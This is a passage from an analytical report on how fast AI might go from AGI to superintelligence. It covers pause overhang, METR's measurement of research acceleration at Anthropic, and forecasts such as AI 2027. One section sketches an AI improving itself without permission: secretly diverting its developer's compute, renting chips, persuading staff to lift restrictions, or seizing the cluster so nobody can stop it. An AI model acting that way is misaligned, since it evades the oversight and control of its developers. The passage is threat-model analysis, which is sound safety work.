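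Their fastest case relies on improvements a developer could add to a finished model within a day. Once these ran low, the time needed to train a new model would limit the pace again. Forethought put the gap between frontier models at one to two years in early 2025, so five years of progress would have contained 2.5 to 5 generations. If a takeoff went through the same number in a month, each generation would have 6 to 12 days, including training. If it took a week, each would have about 1.5 to 3 days.

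Cutting a 90-day training run to six days on the same chips requires a 15-fold gain in efficiency. At Epoch AI's rate of algorithmic progress, that gain would take about two and a half years, and the company would have to use all of it to shorten training rather than improve the models. A one-month takeoff therefore looks possible but demanding if the distance is five years. A one-week takeoff is hard to believe unless the distance is much shorter or AI can cover most of it without pretraining a new model.

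Governments could also make the rounds longer. Ord's theorem rules out a singularity if rounds have a minimum length, and the waiting period Amodei proposes would come close to setting that minimum by law.

### What builds up while self-improvement is suppressed

According to the *overhang* argument, if a restriction on self-improvement works for several years and then fails, the delay makes the eventual takeoff faster. In the meantime, factories keep making chips, companies keep collecting data, and researchers keep publishing ideas that nobody has used AI to exploit. When self-improvement resumes, AI systems can use all of this at once.

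Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, provides equations that make it possible to put rough numbers on the hardware part. Gan, an economist, models the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. Available compute doubles every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of research compute. A year's wait therefore quadruples compute and doubles the speed at which research restarts. If the delay is *d* months, the period that follows it lasts:

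Length in months = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ 2^(*d*/12))

| Delay before the start | Length of the period afterwards | Arrival, compared with no delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | – |
| 1 year | 11 months | 5 months later |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months later |
| 5 years | 1 month | 43 months later |

The endpoint is lower than most definitions of superintelligence, so the table is useful for judging the effect of delay but not the length of a takeoff. It partly supports both sides. A delay always postpones the endpoint, but by less than the length of the delay, and it shortens the period in which AI goes from useful to superhuman. That helps someone who wants more time to prepare but hurts someone who expects to learn mainly by watching the takeoff as it happens.

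*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges the stronger claim that a pause does more harm than good. For that to be true, the rebound would have to be so fast that researchers knew less about alignment at each level of capability than they would have without the pause. A side effect of the pause would then, as the post points out, be larger than its main effect. That can happen, but showing that it would requires a more specific argument than the general observation that chips accumulate during a pause.

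#### How much of the pile would be there

The five-year row depends on compute doubling every six months throughout, which multiplies it about a thousandfold. Investors pay for chips partly because they expect better AI, so a credible restriction would probably slow their spending. If governments froze the stock of chips for the whole delay, the period afterwards would last 18 months again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would reduce the accumulation of ideas by halting dangerous advances in AI. Chips could still accumulate in monitored data centres unless the parties also limited chip production.

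A rule that barred AI only from improving AI software could have the opposite effect, because AGI could still design better chips and help build factories. Davidson and colleagues think the chip-design loop has about a 65% chance of accelerating by itself once AI automates it, and the chip-production loop about 80%, compared with about 50% for software. These are rough guesses that leave out human obstacles such as regulation, but they suggest that a ban on software research alone could produce a much larger overhang than an ordinary pause, because AGI would be adding to the stock of chips.

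Another reply to the overhang argument is that people would use up the easy ideas while AI was barred from research, leaving only hard ones for the restored loop. Jones's equation can be used to check this. Suppose people quadruple the efficiency of AI software by hand, with β = 0.5 and λ = 0.7. Ideas become harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 4^(−0.5), or one half. But the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers, which multiplies it by 4^0.7, or about 2.6. The restored loop therefore starts about 1.3 times as fast as it would have without the work done by hand, and has less improvement left to make. Progress made by hand slows the loop only if β is greater than λ, in which case the loop would have slowed anyway.

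A sudden return also has a disadvantage, because the companies would have had less reason to shorten their training runs in advance, which is the situation in Forethought's slower model. Extra chips could help if a single run could use them all. Otherwise, the first round after a long suppression might take months even with an enormous stock of hardware.

#### Using the delay for safety

Safety research can also advance during the delay. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe over a full-speed takeoff is 75%. If the laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety research while its compute quadruples, it can then follow the original 18-month schedule with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Under these assumptions, the chance of catastrophe falls to 2%, or to 8% if safety research is about 30% less productive than expected.

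Gan took the main inputs from judgements by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Much of the benefit also disappears if lessons from today's models don't apply to stronger ones. The calculation does show that having more chips doesn't force anyone to go faster. A laboratory could use the extra compute to keep to the old pace more safely, but one in a race would be tempted to use it to catch up. Gan also warns that if danger rises more steeply than speed, a rapid catch-up could add risk.

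### Who restores the loop, and with how much compute

The developer, an outsider or the system itself could restore self-improvement, and they would command very different amounts of compute. Gan's equations give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose each of them starts with the same model at the same time, and everyone's compute doubles every six months:

| Research compute, as a share of the leading developer's | Research speed at the start | Time for the 18-month period |
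|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 18 months |
| 10% | 32% | 33 months |
| 1% | 10% | 4.3 years |
| 0.01% | 1% | 7.5 years |

The times differ less than the compute does, because research speed grows only with the square root of compute, and compute keeps growing. If σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute, is as low as some estimates suggest, people with few chips would do much worse.

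#### The developer

A developer is likely to be fastest, because it already has the weights, the chips and the unpublished research. Retraining a removed ability would hardly delay it. The longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used about 0.055% as much computation as their pretraining. A cluster that pretrains a model in 90 days could do that much computation in about 71 minutes. Even if full recovery took 100 times as much, the developer would finish in about five days.

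The developer could then move chips from serving customers to research. Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives this reallocation a central role in takeoffs that last less than a year, since nobody can expand chip production that quickly. A company that had spent years selling access to a restricted AGI would have a huge number of chips to reassign. It would lose income, but might accept that if it expected to reach superintelligence within months.

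#### Outsiders

An outsider could be a criminal group with a stolen model or a government with its own data centres. The criminal group would have to rent or steal compute, and renting tens of thousands of chips would attract attention. A large rival with its own data centres might be nearly as fast as the developer.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a rival country that starts six months behind the leader and gets about 81% of its early progress by picking up the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. If both countries pause for two years while their compute keeps growing, a rival that breaks the agreement needs only 5.7 months. A rival that starts with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. So the longer a restriction lasts, the less warning it gives of a breach, unless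 it also limits chips.

Rivals may also need fewer experiments than the leader, because they can see which approaches worked. Epoch AI's comparison of three companies was inconclusive. The share of compute that MiniMax devoted to final training runs fits the theory, but Z.ai's doesn't. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models and algorithms to copy or steal. This effect would be small if the leader already had a very capable model that could be stolen.

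#### The system itself

A system that tried to improve itself without permission would probably have the least compute, at least at first. If it secretly diverted a thousandth of its developer's cluster, a pretraining run that takes the developer 90 days would take it about 246 years, and the retraining that takes the developer 71 minutes would take it about 50 days. Changing its scaffold, notes and tools would take much less compute, so it would most likely start with those, but in experiments the gains from such changes have levelled off.

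The system could speed up the loop by renting chips or by persuading someone at the company to lift the restriction. If the restriction were lifted, the loop would run at the developer's speed. The worst case is a system that takes control of the developer's cluster, because it would have the same compute as the developer and nobody could order it to stop.

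## Measured acceleration of research inside AI companies

If superintelligence is five years of ordinary progress beyond AGI, a one-month takeoff requires progress to average 60 times the ordinary rate. Anthropic is already improving its models at about twice its old rate, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This is the most detailed outside measurement of recursive self-improvement so far, but most of the evidence behind it is secret.

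### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, says METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic, which it used mostly for data analysis.

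The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR included models Anthropic has never released and dated them by when most employees could first use them. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models itself.

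| Estimate | Rate of progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one year. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to decide which models to include and how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, and the lowest estimates among them show hardly any acceleration.

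METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Not everyone on the team agreed with the overall judgement of a doubling. That judgement also draws on evidence that Anthropic kept private.

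The unreleased models make it harder to believe that there was only a single jump, at the model called Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says someone looking only at public models could reach that conclusion. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9 times, from the 1.7 times Anthropic had published earlier.

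#### How much of the increase comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the increase, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagree about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

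If the rate has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without that help would be:

2 − 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.2 times the old rate

A company in this position that stopped using AI for research would lose about 40% of its speed. That is a large loss for a company in a race, and it would grow if AI became more useful. It would also give the company a strong reason to restore its AI's ability to do research after removing it.

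The self-improvement loop still depends on people. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence it found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

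*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the assessment's most important finding for estimating how long a takeoff would last, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A bottleneck might also appear only at speeds far above today's. A laboratory with enough chips to test twice as many ideas may still have far too few to test 60 times as many.

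Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

#### Two earlier risk reports

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

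The next report, in August, described Anthropic's research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less definite: its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of its leading indicators, as Brinsa reports. The public wording was technically accurate, but "about twice as fast" would have been more informative.

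METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and also says they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, the public learned of it in November, nearly four months later. A takeoff lasting a few weeks would be over before a warning that late arrived.

### The companies' own figures

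Anthropic and OpenAI publish other numbers that look far more dramatic than a doubling. Most of them measure how much the companies use AI or how much code it writes, and estimating the speed of progress from them takes several more steps.

Anthropic puts the share of its R&D work that AI does with only high-level supervision at 26% in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Suppose that AI does this quarter of the work instantly and people do the rest as slowly as ever. The work as a whole would then go only about 1.35 times as fast:

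1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people supervise closely, or smaller, if nobody was waiting for the delegated tasks. The share's growth over five months is more striking than its level, but that growth has to slow down, because a few more months at the same rate would take the share past 100%.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic employees contributed eight times as much code per person per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), writing for METR but giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, tried to convert the figure into *researcher uplift*, the factor by which a researcher's total effective output rises. If each line of code is as good and as concise as before, every economic model Kwa tried gives an uplift from coding agents of more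 than two. That is a big assumption, since AI may write longer programs to do the same job.

OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for internal coding by AI needs similar caution. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, and with such a small starting point, even a small absolute increase looks large when expressed as a multiple.

#### Asking people and testing them

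In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

A more careful survey by METR (2026) shows why self-reports need caution. The technical workers who responded said that AI tools made them three times as fast, at the median, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People may use the extra speed for jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as polishing a chart or testing an unlikely idea. METR found tentative reasons to think that even the smaller figures were too high.

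METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids self-reports altogether. The researchers randomly gave participants one of two models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight:

8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8

This compares one model with another, so it leaves out whatever gain Opus 4.6 already provided over working without AI. But it was a pilot with a single task, and the result could be measured automatically by timing a script. A participant who had to decide which of five research projects to pursue might have gained much less.

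### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

The day after METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not taken part in it or seen the unredacted version, drew a much bigger conclusion from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies roughly ten times as much research labour, and that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. The argument has four steps:

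1. **Better algorithms must be arriving more than twice as fast.** Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, and training compute hasn't sped up. Algorithms therefore have to supply the whole increase, which takes a rate of perhaps 2.5 to 3 times the old one. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
2. **Labour must have risen by more than that.** Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, or 4 to 9 times.
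3. **The increase must be larger still by now.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra guesses about 10 times.
4. **The acceleration continues.** Better AI speeds up researchers further, which produces better AI sooner, and the process reaches superintelligence within a year.

Cotra compares the tenfold figure to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. That is worth far more than the help of nine colleagues, because ten people can't finish one person's train of thought in a tenth of the time.

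#### The first three steps

The first step is mostly arithmetic. If *s* is the old growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and *c* is the growth rate of training compute, doubling the total with *c* unchanged requires:

New rate of algorithmic progress ÷ old rate = 2 + *c*/*s*

The answer is a factor of 3 if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as algorithms. This calculation also assumes that the index tracks their combined contribution and that the estimate of a doubling is correct. Using METR's estimate of 1.4 times for all developers' models instead gives a factor of only 1.6 to 1.8.

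The second step is more fragile because of the assumption about experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, which leaves open whether the compute for experiments grew faster. Tadepalli uses a model, taken from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, in which:

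Software progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as before and the whole increase came from labour, labour must have risen about 5.3 times. If R&D compute rose in step with labour, each needed to rise only 2.5 times. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%, rather than METR's 80%. The argument rests on what Anthropic had reason to do, because the company hasn't published how much R&D compute it used. But if Tadepalli is right, the software loop is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory can't get several times as many chips during a takeoff of a few weeks.

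An error in the other direction is also possible. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, researchers would need an even larger gain in labour to double progress, or no gain would be enough. A measured doubling would be evidence against a compute shortage so severe that no gain in labour could double progress, at least at today's speeds.

The third step relies on the assumption, also built into the research equations, that ideas get harder to find. The size of the adjustment is a guess. Cotra notes that the result is surprisingly close to the 12x figure that Anthropic's staff reported, but people answering a quick poll are probably thinking of their own tasks, and few would subtract the hours spent waiting for an experiment.

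Even a fourfold gain in labour, the low end of the range in Cotra's second step, would have surprised some specialists. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's staff had gained as much as if they did everything, including meetings, at four times normal speed. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

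#### The step to superintelligence

The fourth step depends on the acceleration compounding. METR's main estimate compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it, so it can't show whether the pace was still rising by October 2026. A single doubling of the pace would give the same estimate as the early part of a runaway acceleration.

A toy calculation shows how much depends on this. Measure progress in "old years", the amount made in a year at the rate before October 2025, and start at twice that rate. If every further two old years of progress double the pace again, each block of two takes half as long as the one before:

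12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

If the pace of research doubles after each year's worth of work at the old pace, successive blocks of that size take 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, for a total of 12 months. If the pace never doubles again, five years' worth of work at the old pace takes 30 months. All three cases fit a measured doubling equally well. The first two also have no minimum time for a round of improvement, so their last blocks take less than a day.

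### Reasons to doubt that the loop is running away

Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one-off speed-up that OpenAI had a year earlier, rather than a result of AI assistance. A recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, observes that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. That was when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025. The industry's frontier is also not moving four times as fast as it did originally, as one might expect if AI assistance had caused a second acceleration.

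Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account. By April, three of the four capability measures it tested showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. The account fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 but conflicts with the judgement that AI has since become the main cause. That judgement rests largely on redacted evidence, so outsiders have no good way to choose between the two.

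In September, before METR's assessment, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam raised a broader objection in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues found a much smaller gap, of less than twofold.

Naam argues in part that steady progress has needed exponentially more people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues' figures fit this, with research effort and algorithmic efficiency both roughly tripling each year. When a company can no longer triple its effort by hiring and buying chips, it needs better AI just to maintain its pace, so even a large gain in productivity might produce no acceleration. In the third step, Cotra starts from the same fact but takes it as a sign of how much AI must already be contributing.

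Naam also wrote that there were few signs of acceleration, but METR's data on unreleased models have weakened that claim. The data don't refute the rest of his argument, because a self-improvement loop can double the rate of progress for a while and still be too weak to sustain itself. Naam says he could be wrong and asks for better data, including on how quickly research gets harder.

Another weakness of all these measurements is that they mostly cover tasks with clear answers. AECI is built from benchmarks, and METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Even on such tasks, Anthropic's models now answer so many questions correctly that the tests barely distinguish a good model from a better one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure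 as they improve. A model might double its rate of progress on tasks with clear answers while its ability to choose a good research direction improved no faster than before. That ability would then limit the self-improvement loop as soon as people no longer took part in it.

### A twofold speed-up and a takeoff of weeks

At twice the old rate, five old years of progress take two and a half years. To fit them into a month, the pace would have to rise another 30-fold on average, and to fit them into a week, another 130-fold. METR measured the years before AGI, whereas a takeoff starts when AGI arrives, so what matters is how fast progress has become by then. The next table keeps the assumption that every two old years of progress double the pace:

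| Pace when AGI arrives | Five old years, if the pace keeps doubling | Five old years, if the pace stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old rate | 19.5 months | 30 months |
| 4 times | 10 months | 15 months |
| 16 times | 2.4 months | 3.8 months |
| 64 times | 19 days | 29 days |

In this example, the speed at the start matters more than whether the acceleration continues. For a takeoff to last only weeks, AI progress must be dozens of times faster than its earlier pace by the time AI matches skilled humans at nearly everything, or soon afterwards. If progress sped up gradually, outsiders with access to internal data could see it pass 4, 8 and 16 times the earlier pace first. Going from 2 to 64 times that pace would take almost two years at the rate assumed in the table.

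The research speedup from AI might not rise gradually, because people still do some of the work. If people do the last tenth of it at their old speed, AI can make the whole job at most ten times as fast, however good it is at the other nine-tenths. If a new model takes over that last tenth, the limit disappears, and labour could become hundreds of times as productive within one generation of models. A doubling measured while people are involved therefore doesn't limit how fast research could go without them. The supply of chips for experiments might still limit it, but Anthropic redacted METR's details on bottlenecks.

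Knowing how long each round of improvement takes would help to settle this. METR's public figures give an overall rate with no breakdown by stage of training, as Bot Mutiny notes, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell from them whether the company doubled its pace by completing rounds faster or by gaining more from each one. Shorter rounds would be much stronger evidence for a fast takeoff than larger gains from rounds of the same length.

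## Forecasts and surveys of the time from AGI to superintelligence

Forecasters have to guess how much faster AI research will get and how much of it separates AGI from superintelligence, because the current speed of research doesn't settle either question. Some put their guesses into a simulation, and others state a probability and give their reasons. Few of them measure takeoff from AGI, so their estimates of its length can differ even when they expect the same events.

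### How the AI 2027 forecast works

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from automated programming to superintelligence within a single year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, give the numbers behind that year. They use four milestones:

1. A **superhuman coder** does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.
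2. A **superhuman AI researcher** does the same for the whole of a researcher's job, including the choice of experiments.
3. A **superintelligent AI researcher** is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median one.
4. **Artificial superintelligence** has a similar lead over the best human professional at every cognitive task.

AGI would probably arrive between the second and fourth milestones, since an AI that excels at AI research might still be worse than people at other work.

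For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need to cross it without AI's help and without any more chips. They then estimate how many times AI speeds up the work at the start and end of the gap:

Time for a gap ≈ years people would need ÷ average speed-up from AI

For the first gap, they give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, so that there is no gap at all. Otherwise people would need about four years, and the speed-up would rise from 5 to 25. The middle of that range, in multiplicative terms, is √(5 × 25), or about 11:

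4 years ÷ 11 ≈ 0.36 years, or a little over four months

The full simulation has a median of 0.3 years, partly because it includes the 15% of cases with no gap.

The starting speed-up of 5 is much smaller than the gain in programming, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at about 100 times. Experiments would still take time to run, and people would still choose most of them. But a company could use all its chips on its best project for a while, run smaller experiments and catch bugs before they wasted a run. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a multiple for each of these effects, lowered the result because identical copies share blind spots, and got 5.8.

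The second gap takes more working out. They assume that by the time AI matches a median researcher at the company, the field will have done about 10 years of research at the 2025 pace. If it takes five more years' worth to reach the superhuman researcher, the total has grown 1.5 times. The next gap is twice as large by definition, so the total has to grow 1.5 times twice over:

15 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 34 years

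34 − 15 = 19 more years

If the earlier step had taken 10 years instead of five, the same rule would give 60 years.

| Gap | Years people would need | Speed-up from AI | Median length | 10% chance of this or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4, or none | 5 to 25 | 3.6 months | No gap |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 15 days |
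| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months | 4 days |

The median for the whole path is about a year, longer than the three medians added together, because the second and third gaps each have some chance of taking decades. The 80% range runs from about three months to beyond the year 2100.

The chance of a very short takeoff therefore depends on when the timing starts. The forecast gives a 50% chance that takeoff lasts about eight weeks or less when timed from the superintelligent researcher, but only a 10% chance that it lasts about three months or less when timed from the superhuman coder. The last two gaps together come closest to the step from AGI to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't give a combined length for them, but their median dates for the start and end of that period are nine months apart.

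The calculation sets no minimum time for a training run. A final gap of four days would be too short for a company to pretrain even one new frontier model, so in those cases AI would have to find nearly all the remaining improvement elsewhere.

The speed-ups also have little evidence behind them. For the superhuman researcher, one method gave a speed-up of 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland dropped because it felt too high, and two others gave about 25. For the superintelligent researcher, they multiplied 25 by about 10 to get 250. The 10 comes from asking eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everybody at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was about six times, of which roughly 3.25 came from better choice of experiments. The superintelligent researcher is two such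 jumps ahead, and 3.25² is about 10. If the friends had answered 2 instead of 3.25, the speed-up would be 100, and the second gap would take about 4.6 months instead of three by the simple formula above. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

### Davidson's lower estimate

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy gave a best guess of less than a year for the step from AGI to superintelligence. He uses a similar equation for diminishing returns but gets a slower loop because he expects research to produce smaller gains.

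In one of their worked cases, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a 1.5-fold increase in total research makes an AI researcher about five times as valuable. This gives the ratio λ/β, which says whether each doubling of software comes faster than the last:

log 5 ÷ log 1.5 ≈ 4

Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 by 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland report. With the earlier formula for successive doublings, a first doubling of 30 days and ten doublings in all, these values lead to quite different lengths:

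| λ/β | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 4 | 74 days |
| 2 | 99 days |
| 1.2 | 188 days |

Davidson disagrees with Kokotajlo and Lifland mainly about how to count new abilities. He starts from efficiency, such as how much less compute a 2025 method needs to match a 2015 result. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also ask how much compute a 2015 method would need to match a 2025 result, which might be far more than anybody could supply. They compare this to chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without catching up with the best programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for such gains, but they think doubling is too little. Neither side can measure the right allowance, because nobody has run a 2015 method near the necessary scale.

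In 2025 Davidson gave a 50% chance that full automation of AI research would compress three years of normal AI progress into one. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which he wrote with Houlden, addresses the question. It relies mainly on efficiency trends and converts the gains into numbers of extra researchers working in parallel. If superintelligence were five years of normal progress beyond AGI, a threefold speed-up would shorten that to 20 months. A takeoff of weeks would need a much steeper acceleration, and Davidson's 50% figure doesn't give the probability of that.

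### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

In late December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 calculation with a larger simulation, the AI Futures Model. It lets the supply of chips grow, treats compute for experiments as a separate input, and distinguishes coding from *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Once AI does all the research, how fast AI improves itself depends mostly on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

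With Lifland's median settings, if only research taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In the AI 2027 calculation, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. The change comes mainly from a new estimate of how quickly AI gains taste, which the group based on how fast AI has moved through the human range at other skills. Successive doublings still got faster in 38% of the simulations, and growth in compute and coding can shorten a takeoff even when taste alone can't.

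Lifland then adjusted the results by judgement:

| Time from automated coding to superintelligence | Simulation | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He moved towards a faster takeoff because the simulation leaves out AI's help with making chips and running the wider economy. Laboratories might also switch to research that needs less compute. These figures count from when AI can replace a company's programmers, probably well before AGI, so the step from AGI to superintelligence would be shorter than they suggest. The group says that at the fast end of its simulations, going from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes months. It published no separate figure for a takeoff of weeks.

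#### From February to November 2026

The group revised its forecasts repeatedly in 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than expected. By August the dates were slightly earlier again, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which also began to use estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

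METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled led to a much larger revision. By METR's figures, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, so AI's own contribution was a factor of:

2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say that even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. When they kept only the simulation runs that matched it, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations, which mostly ignore further acceleration, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

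These forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. An early start doesn't guarantee a short takeoff, but if both milestones arrive in 2027, less than a year will separate them.

A weakness of selecting runs this way is that a simulation that gave the present such a low probability may be wrong about other things too, and the few runs that match the present may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the simulation's mistake but didn't reach a firm conclusion.

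*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) varies the model by dividing research taste into two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which AI can practise because it can check the answer. The other is judging whether a better score means anything in real use, which is much harder to check. In this variant, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, but not until February 2029 if the second improves a sixth as fast.

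### Surveys and panels

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of frontier AI companies how fast overall AI progress would be if there were 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing as usual. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that the answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the existing pace, with an average of about 5.

For a takeoff of five ordinary years, those answers would mean:

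| Speed-up | Time to cover five ordinary years |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40 months |
| 5 | 12 months |
| 20 | 3 months |

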